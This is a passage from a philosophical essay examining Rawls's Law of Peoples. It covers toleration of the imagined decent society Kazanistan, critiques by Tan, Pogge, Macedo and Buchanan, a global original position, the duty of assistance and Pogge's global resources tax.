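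If the clause defines human rights by the whole Universal Declaration, however, it includes the right to vote in free elections, and Kazanistan would be in breach as soon as it signed. If the democracy alone decides whether a violation has occurred, it could use the clause to threaten Kazanistan over matters unrelated to human rights, so a joint panel would be a better judge. Kazanistan could also reasonably ask whether the democracy puts the same clause in its agreements with other democracies.

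Suppose the democracy proposes instead that either side may suspend the cuts if the other does not hold multiparty elections in which every adult has an equal vote. Kazanistan could comply only by changing its constitution. If the two countries already trade on good terms and the democracy threatens to withdraw those terms unless Kazanistan accepts, it is using an economic sanction to make a decent people change. If it offers extra tariff cuts as a reward for holding elections, the offer works much like a subsidy for liberalising, and Rawls's objection to incentives applies.

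The democracy might reply that it is neither threatening nor paying anyone, since no country owes another a trade agreement. This is true if it declines for ordinary economic reasons. But if it offers an agreement to every other well-ordered people and refuses Kazanistan because of its constitution, it is not treating Kazanistan as an equal member in good standing, as toleration requires. Two democracies could adopt the clause between themselves without this problem.

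Kazanistan's rulers might even ask for the democracy clause, perhaps because they plan to introduce elections and want to make it harder for their successors to abolish them. Rawls does not discuss this case, but he allows a decent people to request a loan for liberal reform, and the same reasoning would seem to allow the clause. His condition on such loans should then apply too, so Kazanistan should get the same tariff cuts as any other partner, with no bonus for the clause. Otherwise it would be hard to tell whether its rulers wanted elections or lower tariffs.

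## Is it consistent to accept abroad what liberalism forbids at home?

Liberalism forbids a democracy to reserve its highest court for members of one religion, and liberals would call such a law a grave injustice. Yet Rawls asks liberal democracies to accept as an equal a country whose constitution contains that rule. Several of his critics think liberals cannot condemn the rule at home and accept such a country without abandoning their principles.

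Rawls defends his position by analogy with toleration at home (pp. 59–60). A liberal society respects its citizens' religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, including nonliberal ones, as long as citizens pursue them in ways compatible with a reasonable political conception of justice. A church may teach that wives should obey their husbands if it accepts that women have the same legal rights as men. Abroad, a liberal people accepts a nonliberal society as long as its institutions meet certain conditions of right and justice and lead its people to honour a reasonable law for the Society of Peoples. A decent people that honours the Law of Peoples is thus like a church that accepts a liberal constitution.

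The case of a Christian lawyer in Kazanistan is a good test of this analogy. Suppose she wants to sit on her country's highest court, which admits only Muslims, and says publicly that the rule is wrong. Officials don't arrest her, and they answer her objections politely, but they keep the rule. A liberal democracy's constitution would forbid such a rule, so liberals who accept Kazanistan as an equal need to explain why they don't insist on the same protection for her.

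### A church that has taken over the state

The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan has criticised Rawls's analogy between domestic and international toleration since 1998. In *International Toleration* (2005), he argues that liberal toleration at home covers religious, philosophical and moral outlooks but not alternatives to liberal justice. A liberal state lets a church teach that only believers are fit to govern, but refuses to make that teaching law. Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined decent Muslim society, has made it law, so its domestic counterpart is a church that has taken over the government, which no liberal would tolerate.

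Tan finds support in Rawls's own work. Rawls says that a doctrine is not reasonable if it cannot support a democratic society. In *Political Liberalism* he adds that liberals may have to contradict some religious claims, such as the claim that a people's salvation justifies civil strife. Tan thinks that if liberals oppose rival political systems at home, they must oppose them abroad too, unless Rawls can give a reason for treating the two cases differently.

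Tan overstates his case slightly, because liberal states do tolerate nonliberal political opinions. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls would restrict an intolerant sect's freedom only when others reasonably believe that it endangers their own security and the institutions of liberty. So a party that wants to reserve the courts for Christians may publish newspapers and hold rallies, but it may not govern on that basis. Kazanistan's rulers do govern on the equivalent basis, and the lawyer must live under the rule whether or not she accepts the doctrine behind it.

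Rawls can point out that the lawyer may object. Tan replies that in a decent society the hierarchy itself can limit dissent. He imagines women who may challenge their political subordination only through male heads of households, religious leaders or tribal leaders, who are part of the arrangement the women are challenging. Similarly, the lawyer has to persuade the body that represents Christians to take up her case. If its bishops don't want to risk state support for their schools, the government may never hear that any Christian wants the court opened.

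Begby (2010) points out in *Rawlsian Compromises in Peacebuilding?* that Rawls requires every group to have representation but asks almost nothing about how each group chooses its spokesmen or treats its members. Someone can therefore lose influence twice, by belonging to a group with lower status and by having low status within it. Begby thinks women are especially at risk because they belong to every religious and ethnic group. The lawyer, a Christian in a Muslim state, could face both disadvantages if she is a woman in a church that men run.

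Rawls's safeguard for women applies to groups whose human rights a society has violated. It doesn't help the lawyer, because keeping her off the court violates none of her human rights. An elected Christian council would help her, since she could campaign to replace the bishops, but Kazanistan's guidelines do not require elections.

### What happens when she leaves

Liberals can tolerate illiberal churches partly because members can leave. Tan doubts that the freedom to leave protects members enough even at home, but grants for the sake of argument that it does, and denies that the freedom to emigrate gives the same protection. The two columns below compare a church that will not ordain the lawyer with a state that will not let her be a judge.

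| | Her church in a liberal democracy | Her state in Kazanistan |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Only men may be priests | Only Muslims may sit on the highest court |
| Who enforces it | The church, which has no power over outsiders | The government, which has power over everyone in the territory |
| What she can do while she stays | Hold any public office | Practise her religion and her profession, but never hold that office |
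| What she gives up by leaving | Her place in the congregation | Her home, her career and perhaps her language |
| What protects her afterwards | Her citizenship, which she keeps | The laws of another country, if one admits her |

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls calls leaving one's country "a grave step" because we have learned to understand ourselves and our aims in its language and culture. This is his reason for treating a political society differently from an association, so he can hardly treat the two alike when the society is Kazanistan.

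She might also find no country willing to take her, since Rawls allows peoples at least a qualified right to limit immigration. Tan considers whether she could claim asylum. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, and a government that merely keeps someone off a court is not persecuting her. Granting her refugee status anyway would imply that Kazanistan treats its Christians unjustly enough to justify flight, which is inconsistent with its good standing. A liberal country could still admit her as an ordinary immigrant, but this would help her, as a lawyer, more than it would help a Christian farmer.

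### Catholics, Congregationalists and universities

Rawls argues that a people whose own idea of justice is nonliberal can reasonably ask other peoples to treat it as an equal (pp. 69–70). He rejects the objection that a society can claim equal treatment from others only if it treats its own members equally. He thinks equality can hold between groups as well as individuals, if it suits the matter at hand. For example, a government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on questions of policy, although the first is hierarchical and the second is not. Similarly, some universities choose their president by consulting recognised groups, while others hold elections in which even undergraduates vote, sometimes with extra votes for members of higher status. Rawls sees nothing wrong with treating such universities as equals in some circumstances.

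Equality abroad does not simply contradict inequality at home. Suppose Kazanistan and a liberal democracy share a river. How much water each may take should depend on need, past use and the effect on the other side, not on how either country picks its judges. The lawyer also has an interest in this kind of equality, because she drinks the water.

But Rawls's comparison with churches and universities doesn't answer Tan. Catholics and Congregationalists live under one constitution, which guarantees them the same vote and access to public office whatever their church decides about priests. If a university could bar its graduates from public office for life, other universities might still lend it books, but nobody would call its internal rules a mere difference in organisation. Kazanistan has this kind of power over the lawyer, and no higher constitution protects her. Rawls also claims only that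 equality is proper "in certain matters". This supports giving Kazanistan equal standing over rivers, trade and treaties, but it doesn't show that its treatment of Christians should have no effect on its standing.

### Why not compromise with nonliberals at home?

In *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, Pogge (2004) uses the term "normative individualism" for the view that only the interests of individual human beings should count in settling moral questions. Rawls reasons this way about a single society but not about relations between societies, partly to accommodate peoples that may not share the view. Pogge asks why liberals should accommodate opponents of individualism when they design the global order but not when they design their own country's institutions.

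If a third of a liberal democracy's citizens wanted to reserve its highest court for Christians, liberals would not offer them three of the nine seats as a compromise. Yet they accept that the rulers of Rawls's imaginary Kazanistan may reserve every seat for Muslims. Pogge also doubts that the international arrangement is a real compromise, because he cannot see that decent peoples concede anything. He has a point, since Rawls defines a decent people as one that already wants peace and honours human rights.

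Pogge's own essay contains the material for a partial answer. He criticises moral theories that consider only how people fare and ignore how institutions treat them. He thinks citizens who help impose an institutional order should give more weight to harms that officials inflict in their name than to equal harms that the order fails to prevent. If a liberal democracy barred Muslims from its highest court, its citizens would be inflicting the exclusion, whereas Kazanistan's rulers inflict the exclusion there, even if the democracy has normal relations with them. So liberals can hold their own constitution to a stricter standard than other people's without thinking that the lawyer matters less than their fellow citizens.

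But this defends leaving Kazanistan alone better than it defends recognising its government. Liberal governments affect the lawyer when they accept Kazanistan's rulers as the legitimate voice of its people. Tan cites Pogge's view that other countries need not recognise an authoritarian government's right to borrow money or sell natural resources on its people's behalf. A government that accepts such contracts helps give those rulers their power. Kazanistan's rulers are much better than most authoritarians, and the lawyer's group has some influence on how they spend the money, but liberals still can't claim to be bystanders.

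Pogge also asks why Rawls assumes that decent societies would reject normative individualism. Defenders of nonliberal societies often stress that people feel happy and secure in them and find liberal societies disorienting. These are claims about what is good for individuals. Rawls himself says that the representatives of decent peoples care about the good of those they represent (p. 69), so they might accept an international agreement that gave some weight to the interests of persons.

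Pogge may well be right about this, but that would not entitle the lawyer to a seat on the court. Kazanistan's rulers could say that a Christian's welfare matters as much as a Muslim's, and that both are better off if Muslims interpret the law. One can believe that only individuals ultimately matter without believing that they should have equal political rights. So this question is a bigger problem for Rawls's decision to count only peoples in the international agreement than for his decision to tolerate Kazanistan.

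Pogge's last question is whether Rawls keeps a place for decent societies as a matter of principle. If that place depends on such societies existing, Rawls should show that some do. If it doesn't, he needs to explain why liberals should indefinitely keep an equal place for societies he considers morally flawed. The comparison with religious toleration fails here too. At home, Rawls expresses no preference among reasonable doctrines and expects them all to survive, whereas he ranks liberal societies above decent ones and hopes that everyone will eventually live under liberal institutions.

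### One test in two places

Thomas Porter's *Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration* (2012) defends Rawls differently. Critics usually assume that Rawls justifies the Law of Peoples to decent peoples because he already thinks they deserve toleration, which would make the argument circular. Porter rejects this explanation. As Pietro Maffettone summarises Porter's alternative in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, the analogy between churches and peoples rests on a principle about justification, which requires liberals to give reasons to nonliberals who are willing to comply, for the right reasons, with a liberal conception of justice.

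On this reading, Rawls applies the same test at home and abroad. Liberals accommodate nonliberals who will abide by fair terms and resist those who won't. At home, the terms include equal rights for all citizens. A church that ordains only men can accept those terms, but a party that wants to close the courts to Muslims cannot. Abroad, the terms are the eight principles. Kazanistan accepts them, so it is like the church. An outlaw state is like the party because it rejects terms that other peoples are willing to keep.

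*The coherence and defensibility of Rawls' law of peoples*, a thesis from the London School of Economics, defends a similar view. It argues that Rawls's two theories differ because they apply a single idea of public justification in different political contexts. Nili, in *A Poggean passport for fairness?*, also contests Pogge's claim that the two theories are incompatible as ideals. Nili wants critics to spend more time on Pogge's other complaint, that the Law of Peoples is too far from the actual world to guide liberal governments.

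I think this is the best reply to the charge of a double standard, and it answers Pogge's question about nonliberals at home. But it handles the lawyer's case less well. She too is willing to live with others on fair terms, even more than her rulers are, since she would give Muslims and Christians the same rights. Liberal governments owe Kazanistan reasons that its representatives can accept, but they owe her none because she is not a party to the agreement. Porter's principle specifies what liberals owe the parties, but it doesn't explain why the parties are peoples.

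The same gap appears in Tan's exchange with Samuel Freeman. Like Kreide, Tan expects liberal peoples to write liberal rights for everyone into the Law of Peoples. He argues that Rawls cannot appeal to toleration to stop them, since the agreement is supposed to determine whom to tolerate. Freeman answers that, behind the veil of ignorance, the representatives of liberal peoples care only about justice in their own societies. They have reason to want every society to honour human rights, because governments that abuse their own members tend to endanger the peace, but no such reason to want every society to be liberal.

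Tan concedes that Freeman may be right about what these representatives would want, and concludes that a liberal theory should represent individuals instead of peoples. Freeman's defence also has the awkward consequence that the lawyer's protection against torture is a by-product of other countries' concern for their own safety. Most liberals think that other countries should object to her torture for her sake.

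### Does Kazanistan oppress her?

The British political philosopher Simon Caney (2002) and Blain Neufeld (2005) argue that the idea of a decent people conflicts with Rawls's own political liberalism. Maffettone reconstructs their objection from three claims in *Political Liberalism*:

- Diversity of religion and philosophy is a permanent feature of a democratic society.
- A society can maintain a shared allegiance to one comprehensive doctrine only through the oppressive use of state power.
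- A democratic regime can last without deep conflict only if its citizens support it freely.

Kazanistan has several religions, a constitution based on Islam and, according to Rawls, the willing support of its members. If the second claim applies to Kazanistan, this combination looks impossible. Either its rulers are oppressing people or Islam should be losing its influence over the state.

Maffettone replies that a state can curtail differences without oppressing anyone. Every state does so, for example by making all children go to school or conducting trials in one language. He again objects that the critics judge oppression by a liberal standard. He adds that the deep pluralism Rawls describes develops under free institutions, so people who grow up in a decent society may be less divided to begin with. He accepts, however, that they will still disagree and that the government may not simply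 suppress their disagreements.

The first reply works against anyone who calls Kazanistan oppressive because it is not liberal and then cites the oppression as evidence against Rawls. But the lawyer can object without calling it oppressive. She can say that her country will never let her be a judge because of her religion, and Rawls agrees that this is unjust by liberal principles. The second reply may help her. If Kazanistan's members disagree less because its institutions expose them to fewer alternatives, their agreement is weaker evidence that the institutions deserve support. Tan similarly suspects that when nobody in a society dissents at all, its government has succeeded at indoctrination.

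Rawls has a simpler answer to Caney and Neufeld. His claim about oppression concerns what it takes to keep a whole society attached to one doctrine, and Kazanistan does not try to do this, since it lets its Christians remain Christians. It gives one religion a privileged role in government, which a state can do without forcing anyone to believe. British law, for example, requires the monarch to be in communion with the Church of England, and Catholics cannot succeed to the throne. But a Catholic can be prime minister or sit on the Supreme Court, so the rule does British citizens very little harm. A state can therefore reserve an office for one religion without oppressing believers of other faiths, but the injustice grows with the importance of the office.

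### Self-government

Stephen Macedo (2004), in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, defends Rawls but rejects a common explanation of why he treats the domestic and international cases differently. On that explanation, peoples can agree on less than citizens can because the world is more diverse than any single country. If this were right, the content of justice would depend on how much people happen to disagree. Macedo thinks liberals should respect decent peoples because collective self-government is morally important. This would also answer Pogge's last question, since liberals would owe respect to any self-governing people as a matter of principle, however many such peoples there are.

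Macedo argues that a people deserves full respect only if its institutions include dissenters, minorities and the most disadvantaged and give them a voice, and only if those in power genuinely respond. Its members must also regard its laws as morally binding. He uses this demanding standard to answer the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued in *Women and the Law of Peoples* (2002) that there are "no obstacles to justifying the same norms" of basic entitlement for everyone in the world. Macedo thinks that she and other cosmopolitans raise important concerns but overlook that Rawls requires much more than a few human rights.

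Macedo is right that Rawls requires more, but this doesn't remove Nussbaum's worry. He notes that a decent people may exclude women or religious minorities from higher political offices. If women in Kazanistan were barred from those offices, a women's council could explain why this was wrong, and the government could listen carefully and refuse, year after year. By Macedo's standard, that would be a response. The lawyer, too, has a voice in a government that she may never join, and whether this amounts to governing herself depends on how much a voice is worth without any prospect of power.

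Andrew Kuper (2000) makes the general form of this objection in arguing for a law of persons in place of a law of peoples. He thinks persons' interests are what ultimately matter. If, as Maffettone holds, a people's right to govern itself rests on what self-government does for its members, we have to count what it does for the lawyer. She benefits from laws written by people who know her country, and probably from not living under a foreign power. But she benefits less than a Muslim with the same talents, because he can become a judge and she can't. Maffettone does not claim to have shown how much weight self-determination should have against her interest in equality.

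Self-government also makes the lawyer's treatment depend on where the border lies. Suppose she lives in a province of a liberal democracy where most people are Muslims who want to reserve the local courts for members of their faith. The national constitution forbids it, and liberals everywhere would support her. If the province had instead become independent a century ago, and had since consulted its Christians and honoured human rights, liberals would have to welcome it as an equal, even though the same courts were closed to the same family. Macedo can say that the independent province is a political community with its own institutions, for which its members are responsible, while before independence it shared that responsibility with the rest of the country. This difference explains why fellow citizens had a right to interfere before and foreigners don't now, but it doesn't make the rule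 any easier to justify to her.

Maffettone, drawing partly on David Reidy, another defender of Rawls, describes a conflict between justifying terms to everyone willing to keep them and wanting every society to treat its members as equals. The conflict doesn't show in domestic politics because the terms liberals offer their fellow citizens already include equality. But liberals have to choose between the two aims in dealing with Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined example of a decent nonliberal society. So Rawls's position can be consistent and still require liberals to give up something they care about.

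### What would refusal do for her?

Rawls's critics can oppose tolerating Kazanistan without supporting an invasion. Tan separates judging a government from enforcing the judgment, and thinks that a war to open Kazanistan's courts would almost certainly fail the usual tests for a just war, such as proportionality. He would deny Kazanistan good standing and let liberal governments press for reform through public criticism, trade incentives and, in the right conditions, trade penalties. They could also limit membership of trading blocs to countries that carry out liberal reforms, as the European Union does. He would keep the United Nations open to all countries, since even illegitimate governments have to talk to one another. He expects liberal countries to accept criticism in return, such as criticism of the American death penalty.

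Caney and Pogge, whom Tan cites on this point, think that withholding recognition both affirms what justice requires and gives decent peoples an incentive to become liberal. Under Rawls's rules, foreign churches and foundations may support the lawyer, but foreign governments may not use trade to help her. Under Tan's rules, those governments could offer Kazanistan lower tariffs in return for opening the court. This might work, or it might let the rulers present her as an agent of foreign powers. Tan recognises that military action can strengthen a country's conservatives by provoking resentment, but he doesn't discuss whether tariffs could do the same.

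Tan goes too far in saying that Rawls leaves liberals with no principled basis for criticising decent peoples. Rawls concedes that decent societies fall short of liberal justice and denies only that this justifies giving them lower standing. The deeper disagreement is over whether liberals should aim to transform decent peoples. Tan agrees with the American philosopher Thomas Nagel that they should, though they may have to accommodate these peoples in practice. He would therefore move this accommodation into nonideal theory, as something to accept until a world of liberal societies is possible.

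This would bring the international theory closer to the domestic one, where liberals never treat a religious test for judges as part of the ideal. But Rawls could not accept it without changing what he offers Kazanistan. As Pogge observes, the accommodation can have the effects Rawls wants only if decent peoples are sure their equal place is secure, however few or weak they become. Rulers who learned that liberals regarded their membership as a temporary concession would have little reason to trust it. Rawls can assure them only by accepting that the Society of Peoples could reach its final goal even if Kazanistan still barred Christians from becoming judges.

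## Should persons rather than peoples make the contract, and would they share wealth?

In Rawls's international original position, each representative speaks for a whole people. Nobody represents individuals, such as a Christian lawyer in Kazanistan or a landless labourer in a poor country whose government passes every test of decency. Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), and Thomas Pogge, in *Realizing Rawls* (1989), proposed a single original position for everyone in the world, in which representatives do not know their clients' nationality, class or religion.

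In his domestic theory, Rawls regards a person's race, sex, talents and inherited wealth as morally arbitrary because nobody has earned them, and he wants institutions that stop them from determining how people's lives go. Tan (2001), in *Critical Notice*, explains that Beitz and Pogge add nationality to the list. Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, points out that it hardly matters whether a child is born in Kansas or Iowa, but it matters a great deal whether she is born in Mexico or the United States. He thinks Americans owe Mexicans a justification for a difference that large.

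### One meeting for the whole world

In 1971 Rawls left it unclear whom the delegates to his second meeting represent. Stoian (2012), in *Global or National Justice*, reports that Pogge considered two readings, delegates for persons and delegates for states, and then rejected the two-meeting scheme altogether. Pogge argued that parties who settled domestic justice first would regret their choice when they learned that their society belongs to a larger system. For instance, they might choose economic rules that give the worst-off workers steady jobs in textile mills, then discover that a foreign tariff can close the mills.

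If the parties to the single meeting reason as Rawls's domestic parties do, they will adopt his domestic principles for the whole world. A party who might represent the lawyer, a Muslim judge in Kazanistan or a Swede will insist on the same basic liberties everywhere, including the vote, and on fair access to public office, and these demands alone rule out Kazanistan's constitution.

The parties will want people with equal talent and motivation to have roughly equal chances wherever they are born, and they will apply the difference principle worldwide. Suppose that under present trade rules the poorest tenth of humanity gets $600 a year and the richest tenth gets $60,000, while under other rules they would get $900 and $55,000. The parties will choose the other rules, and they will accept the remaining gap only if narrowing it further would make the poorest worse off.

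None of this requires a world government. Pogge points out in *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* that Rawls's domestic criterion compares feasible arrangements and does not prescribe any one of them. If a world state would endanger people's liberties, the criterion counts against it, and the parties can consider something like the European Union instead. Pogge adds that Rawls designed his criterion for a closed and more or less self-sufficient society, and that the world fits this description better than any country does.

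### Does Rawls's reply beg the question?

Rawls answers in section 11.1 of his book (pp. 82–83) that a single meeting of all persons would give everyone the equal rights of citizens in a constitutional democracy from the outset. A liberal people that followed this approach would press every other society until all were liberal. This amounts to saying "that only a liberal democratic society can be acceptable", as Tan quotes him, which is the point in dispute. As with sanctions, he thinks nobody can know whether this is true before working out a reasonable Law of Peoples.

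A cosmopolitan can answer that a single original position for all persons starts from the premise that they are free and equal, and that the demand for liberal societies everywhere is a conclusion from it. Rawls draws the same conclusion from the same premise within a single society. If a citizen who wants an official church objects that the procedure assumed its conclusion, Rawls doesn't accept the objection.

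Rawls treats the domestic and international cases differently because he draws the premise of free and equal persons from ideas that the citizens of a democracy already share, and he does not think that all peoples share them. Chen disputes this. He sorts the major states by civilisation, using the political scientist Samuel Huntington's classification, and finds the premise implicit in the constitutions of most influential countries and in the basic documents of international law. This is some evidence that the idea is not peculiar to the West. But a state can proclaim equality in its constitution and still keep a religious test for judges, so the words alone don't show what its people accept.

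Rawls's own procedure is open to the same charge. His parties represent peoples, whom he treats as equals, so none of them has a reason to ask for equality inside Kazanistan. A critic could say that he has assumed that decent societies are acceptable. He would deny it, because he argues for their acceptance separately, from respect, self-determination and the prospect of reform. In that case, their acceptance depends entirely on those arguments. Neither original position can settle the matter, because the result of each reflects the idea of equality built into it. Rawls's reply therefore keeps the single meeting from refuting him, but it doesn't show that peoples are the right parties.

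The reply also attributes to cosmopolitans a stricter view than Pogge holds. Pogge agrees with Rawls that a just world order can contain societies that follow a nonliberal idea of justice (p. 196), and he thinks a liberal world has room for some of them just as a liberal country has room for some nonliberal sects. It is less clear which countries would qualify. He also expects committed liberals to want a law that guarantees everyone the full list of human rights, including the free speech, democratic rights and equal liberty of conscience that Rawls leaves out. A country that honoured all of these could still have a state religion or a strict public morality, but it couldn't reserve its courts for Muslims, so Pogge probably wouldn't accept Kazanistan.

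### Societies as agents

In his 2000 article on the book, Beitz traces the main theoretical difference between Rawls and the cosmopolitans to Rawls's tendency to treat a society as a moral agent in its own right, one that has its own interests and can bear responsibility over time for what it has done.

Both features affect what peoples would agree to about wealth. If a people's basic interest is in living under just or decent institutions, its representative has little reason to ask for more wealth once those institutions are in place. And if Kazanistan is a single agent that lasts for centuries, it seems fair that it should bear the consequences in 2050 of a choice it made in 1990, much as a man who spent his savings last year goes without a holiday this year.

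The comparison fails because the man who goes without spent the money himself, whereas most people living in Kazanistan in 2050 were children or not yet born in 1990. Tan reports Beitz's earlier comparison with children who suffer for their parents' bad choices. Nobody thinks the children's hardship matters less because their parents are responsible for it. Tan adds that some adults in a hierarchical society had no part in the decision either.

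A defender of Rawls can fairly reply that citizens always inherit public debts and treaties, and that no country could borrow or make treaties if they didn't. This shows that later generations must bear some of the burden of earlier decisions. Pogge agrees that a self-governing people should bear a disproportionate share of the results of its decisions, and denies only that it should bear them all.

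### Buchanan's vanished world

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan is willing to let representatives of peoples choose the principles that govern relations between states. But he argues in *Rules for a Vanished Westphalian World* (2000) that Rawls describes a world that no longer exists. "Westphalian" refers to the treaties of 1648, commonly associated with the system of independent sovereign states.

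Buchanan's first charge is that Rawls overlooks a global basic structure. Rawls makes the basic structure of a society the main subject of justice because it shapes its members' prospects so deeply. Buchanan thinks institutions beyond any one country's control now do something similar; the rules on trade, patents and international lending are possible examples. On Stoian's account, Buchanan expects the representatives of peoples to respond with three further principles: equality of opportunity among peoples, an equal part for peoples in running international institutions, and a limit on economic inequality. Even a steeply hierarchical people could agree to the limit, because it would apply between peoples and not among its own members.

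He also charges that the populations of most states are not "peoples" in Rawls's sense. Many states contain several groups with different languages, histories and loyalties, and some of these groups want self-government or independence. A representative who knew she might speak for such a state would want rules about autonomy, secession and the treatment of minorities, which the eight principles almost entirely lack. Pogge mentions the Kurds because they are divided among several states. If they are a people, the first principle seems to protect their independence, but if they are not, the governments of those states speak for them, including any they are in conflict with. Rawls's method does not settle whether they are a people, because he begins with societies whose members already want to live under one government.

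Stoian accepts that a global structure constrains people's lives, but denies that it requires Rawls's domestic principles. A state must coerce its members for them to cooperate, whereas internally just states could cooperate without coercion. Stoian would therefore make the global system less coercive, and thinks this would happen if governments fully honoured Rawls's equality of peoples. A poor but just society could then decide whether, and how far, to enter the world economy.

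This underestimates how much a country can lose by staying out. The United States exported only about a tenth of its economic output when Samuel Freeman wrote his general study of Rawls, and it might manage with much less trade. But a small country that must import its fuel and medicines would suffer so much from refusing a trade agreement that the other side has most of the bargaining power.

### The duty of assistance

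Rawls does require well-ordered peoples to help burdened societies, under his eighth principle. The target is to enable a burdened society to manage its own affairs reasonably and rationally and to join the Society of Peoples (p. 111). The duty ends when the society reaches that target, even if other peoples are still much richer. Rawls compares it with the duty to save for later generations, which likewise aims at just institutions rather than ever-increasing wealth.

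Assistance does not aim at a particular level of income. Rawls believes that a country's prosperity depends mainly on its political culture and the industriousness of its members, and cites Japan, which has few natural resources, as an example (p. 108). Assistance may therefore consist of training judges or fighting corruption as much as sending money. It must also cover basic needs, which Rawls defines as what people must have to take advantage of the rights and opportunities of their society (p. 38). Where people must be able to read to follow a court case or apply for a job, basic needs include schooling as well as food.

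Freeman argues that critics underrate how much the duty of assistance demands. He reads it as a duty of justice, not charity. Since Rawls likens it to the duty to save for later generations, which takes priority over the difference principle, Freeman infers that assistance does too. If a rich democracy could spend $10 billion either on raising the wages of its worst-paid workers or on helping a burdened neighbour that cannot staff its schools and courts, on Freeman's reading it should help the neighbour first. Few rich democracies behave like this, and many of their voters would find this priority harder to accept than a modest global tax.

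Tan objects that assistance takes the existing ownership of the world's wealth as given. A donor gives from its own wealth, so it can attach conditions. If justice already assigned part of that wealth to the poor country, a transfer would be more like repaying a debt. Freeman's reading doesn't fully answer this objection, because peoples can owe one another help as a matter of justice even if their present holdings are taken as given.

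### Two pairs of societies

Rawls defends the cut-off point with two examples, each comparing two liberal or decent societies (pp. 117–118). In the first, the societies begin with the same wealth. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers to remain pastoral and leisurely, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. In the second, both societies have rapidly growing populations. One brings its growth down to zero, and the other doesn't, for religious and cultural reasons that its women freely hold. Some decades later, the first has a higher income per person. Rawls thinks it "seems unacceptable" to tax the richer society in either pair for the benefit of the poorer.

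Suppose the industrial and the pastoral society both start with an income of $10,000 per person, their populations are equal and constant, and a decent regime needs about $6,000 per person. Income per person stays the same in the pastoral society but grows by 2 per cent a year in the industrial one, reaching about $20,000 after 35 years and about $40,000 after 70. The table compares three rules, ignoring their effects on people's willingness to save. Under the levy, each society pays 1 per cent of its income into a fund that goes entirely to the poorer one.

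| Rule | Industrial, year 35 | Pastoral, year 35 | Industrial, year 70 | Pastoral, year 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of assistance | $20,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Levy of 1 per cent | $19,800 | $10,200 | $39,600 | $10,400 |
| Equal incomes | $15,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The duty of assistance never applies, because the pastoral society is always above $6,000. Rawls's example is a strong objection to the rule of equal incomes, which by year 70 takes $15,000 a year from each member of the industrial society for the benefit of people who chose an easier life. It is a much weaker objection to the levy, which costs each member of the industrial society $400 and leaves them nearly four times as rich as members of the pastoral society.

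Rawls's example of the industrial and pastoral societies doesn't refute a global difference principle either. That principle lets the industrial society keep whatever it needs as an incentive to save, if its saving benefits the world's poorest. The principle can also take account of leisure. In his later domestic theory, Rawls suggested counting leisure among the primary goods, so that people who choose not to work have no claim on those who do. If leisure also counts between societies, the pastoral society has taken part of its wealth in free time, and its members may not be worse off.

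That answer covers the people who made the choice but not their children. In year 35, nobody under 53 was old enough to vote when the original decision was made. A 25-year-old woman who wants to build a factory lives in a country with little capital and few engineers, and she can't trade her parents' leisure for either. Freeman says a transfer would relieve people of responsibility for their own choices, since he thinks each reasonable member of the poorer society endorses its policy. The woman may endorse the policy because she grew up there, but she didn't choose it.

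The second example makes this harder for Rawls. Where families are large, each child has a smaller share of the country's land, schools and capital, and no child chose how many siblings to have. The women's freedom is a good reason for other peoples not to interfere with their decisions, but it isn't obviously a reason for the children to bear all the consequences.

### A tax on resources

Pogge wrote *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* in response to Rawls's 1993 lecture. For the sake of argument, he sets aside much of the cosmopolitan position. He lets peoples make the contract, supposes that borders separate them neatly, and ignores the conquests that created many of those borders. He argues that peoples would still choose to limit inequality among themselves, and offers a global resources tax as an example of how.

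Under Pogge's tax, each people keeps full control of the resources in its territory. Saudi Arabia could leave its oil in the ground and pay nothing, but it would pay a proportional tax on any crude it extracted. The tax could also cover some uses of land and the pollution of air and water. Resource-rich countries would share the burden with consumers elsewhere, such as Japanese drivers, because the price of oil would rise. Pogge justifies the tax on the ground that humankind has a minority stake in the planet's resources, like a shareholder who receives a dividend but has no vote on how managers run the firm.

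He sets the revenue at up to 1 per cent of world product, then about $270 billion a year. This was less than the annual American defence budget, but it would have given the poorest billion people $270 each. A tax of $2 a barrel on crude oil would raise about a sixth of the total and add about five cents to the price of a gallon.

Governments would collect the money however they liked and transfer it through a body such as the World Bank. In a world of just societies, it would go directly to the governments of the poorest, according to income per person and population. In the actual world, a corrupt government could lose its payments, and the money could go through United Nations agencies or charities, or to another country where it would do more good. Economists and lawyers would draw up the rules, aiming for the greatest long-run benefit to the world's poorest people. If a country didn't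 pay, the others would put duties on its trade until they had recovered the sum and their costs, so the scheme wouldn't need a world government to enforce it.

Pogge first argues that representatives of peoples would have reason to agree to this tax if they cared at least a little about their members' standard of living. In his example, a representative has an even chance of speaking for a people with an income of $20,000 a head or one with $1,000, and the tax would move $200 from each person in the first to each person in the second. She is as likely to gain $200 a head as to lose it, but $200 is a hundredth of the richer people's income and a fifth of the poorer people's, so the possible gain matters more to her than the possible loss.

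In the 1993 lecture, as Pogge reads it, each people's representative cares only about the justice of that people's own institutions. Pogge replies that such representatives would at most be indifferent to the tax, and would favour it once they considered that large inequalities let rich foreigners corrupt the institutions of poor countries, by bribing officials or backing a friendly faction in a coup. A representative who might speak for a poor country would therefore want smaller inequalities.

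The book strengthens Pogge's position in one respect, because Rawls now includes the well-being of a people's citizens among that people's interests (p. 34). Rawls still resists Pogge's conclusion, saying that a people dissatisfied with its wealth can save more or borrow from others (p. 114). This is reasonable if the causes of poverty lie mainly within the country, and as evidence that they do, Rawls notes that countries with similar resources fare very differently. Pogge replies by analogy that some students in a class do well and others badly, but this doesn't show that the quality of the teaching makes no difference.

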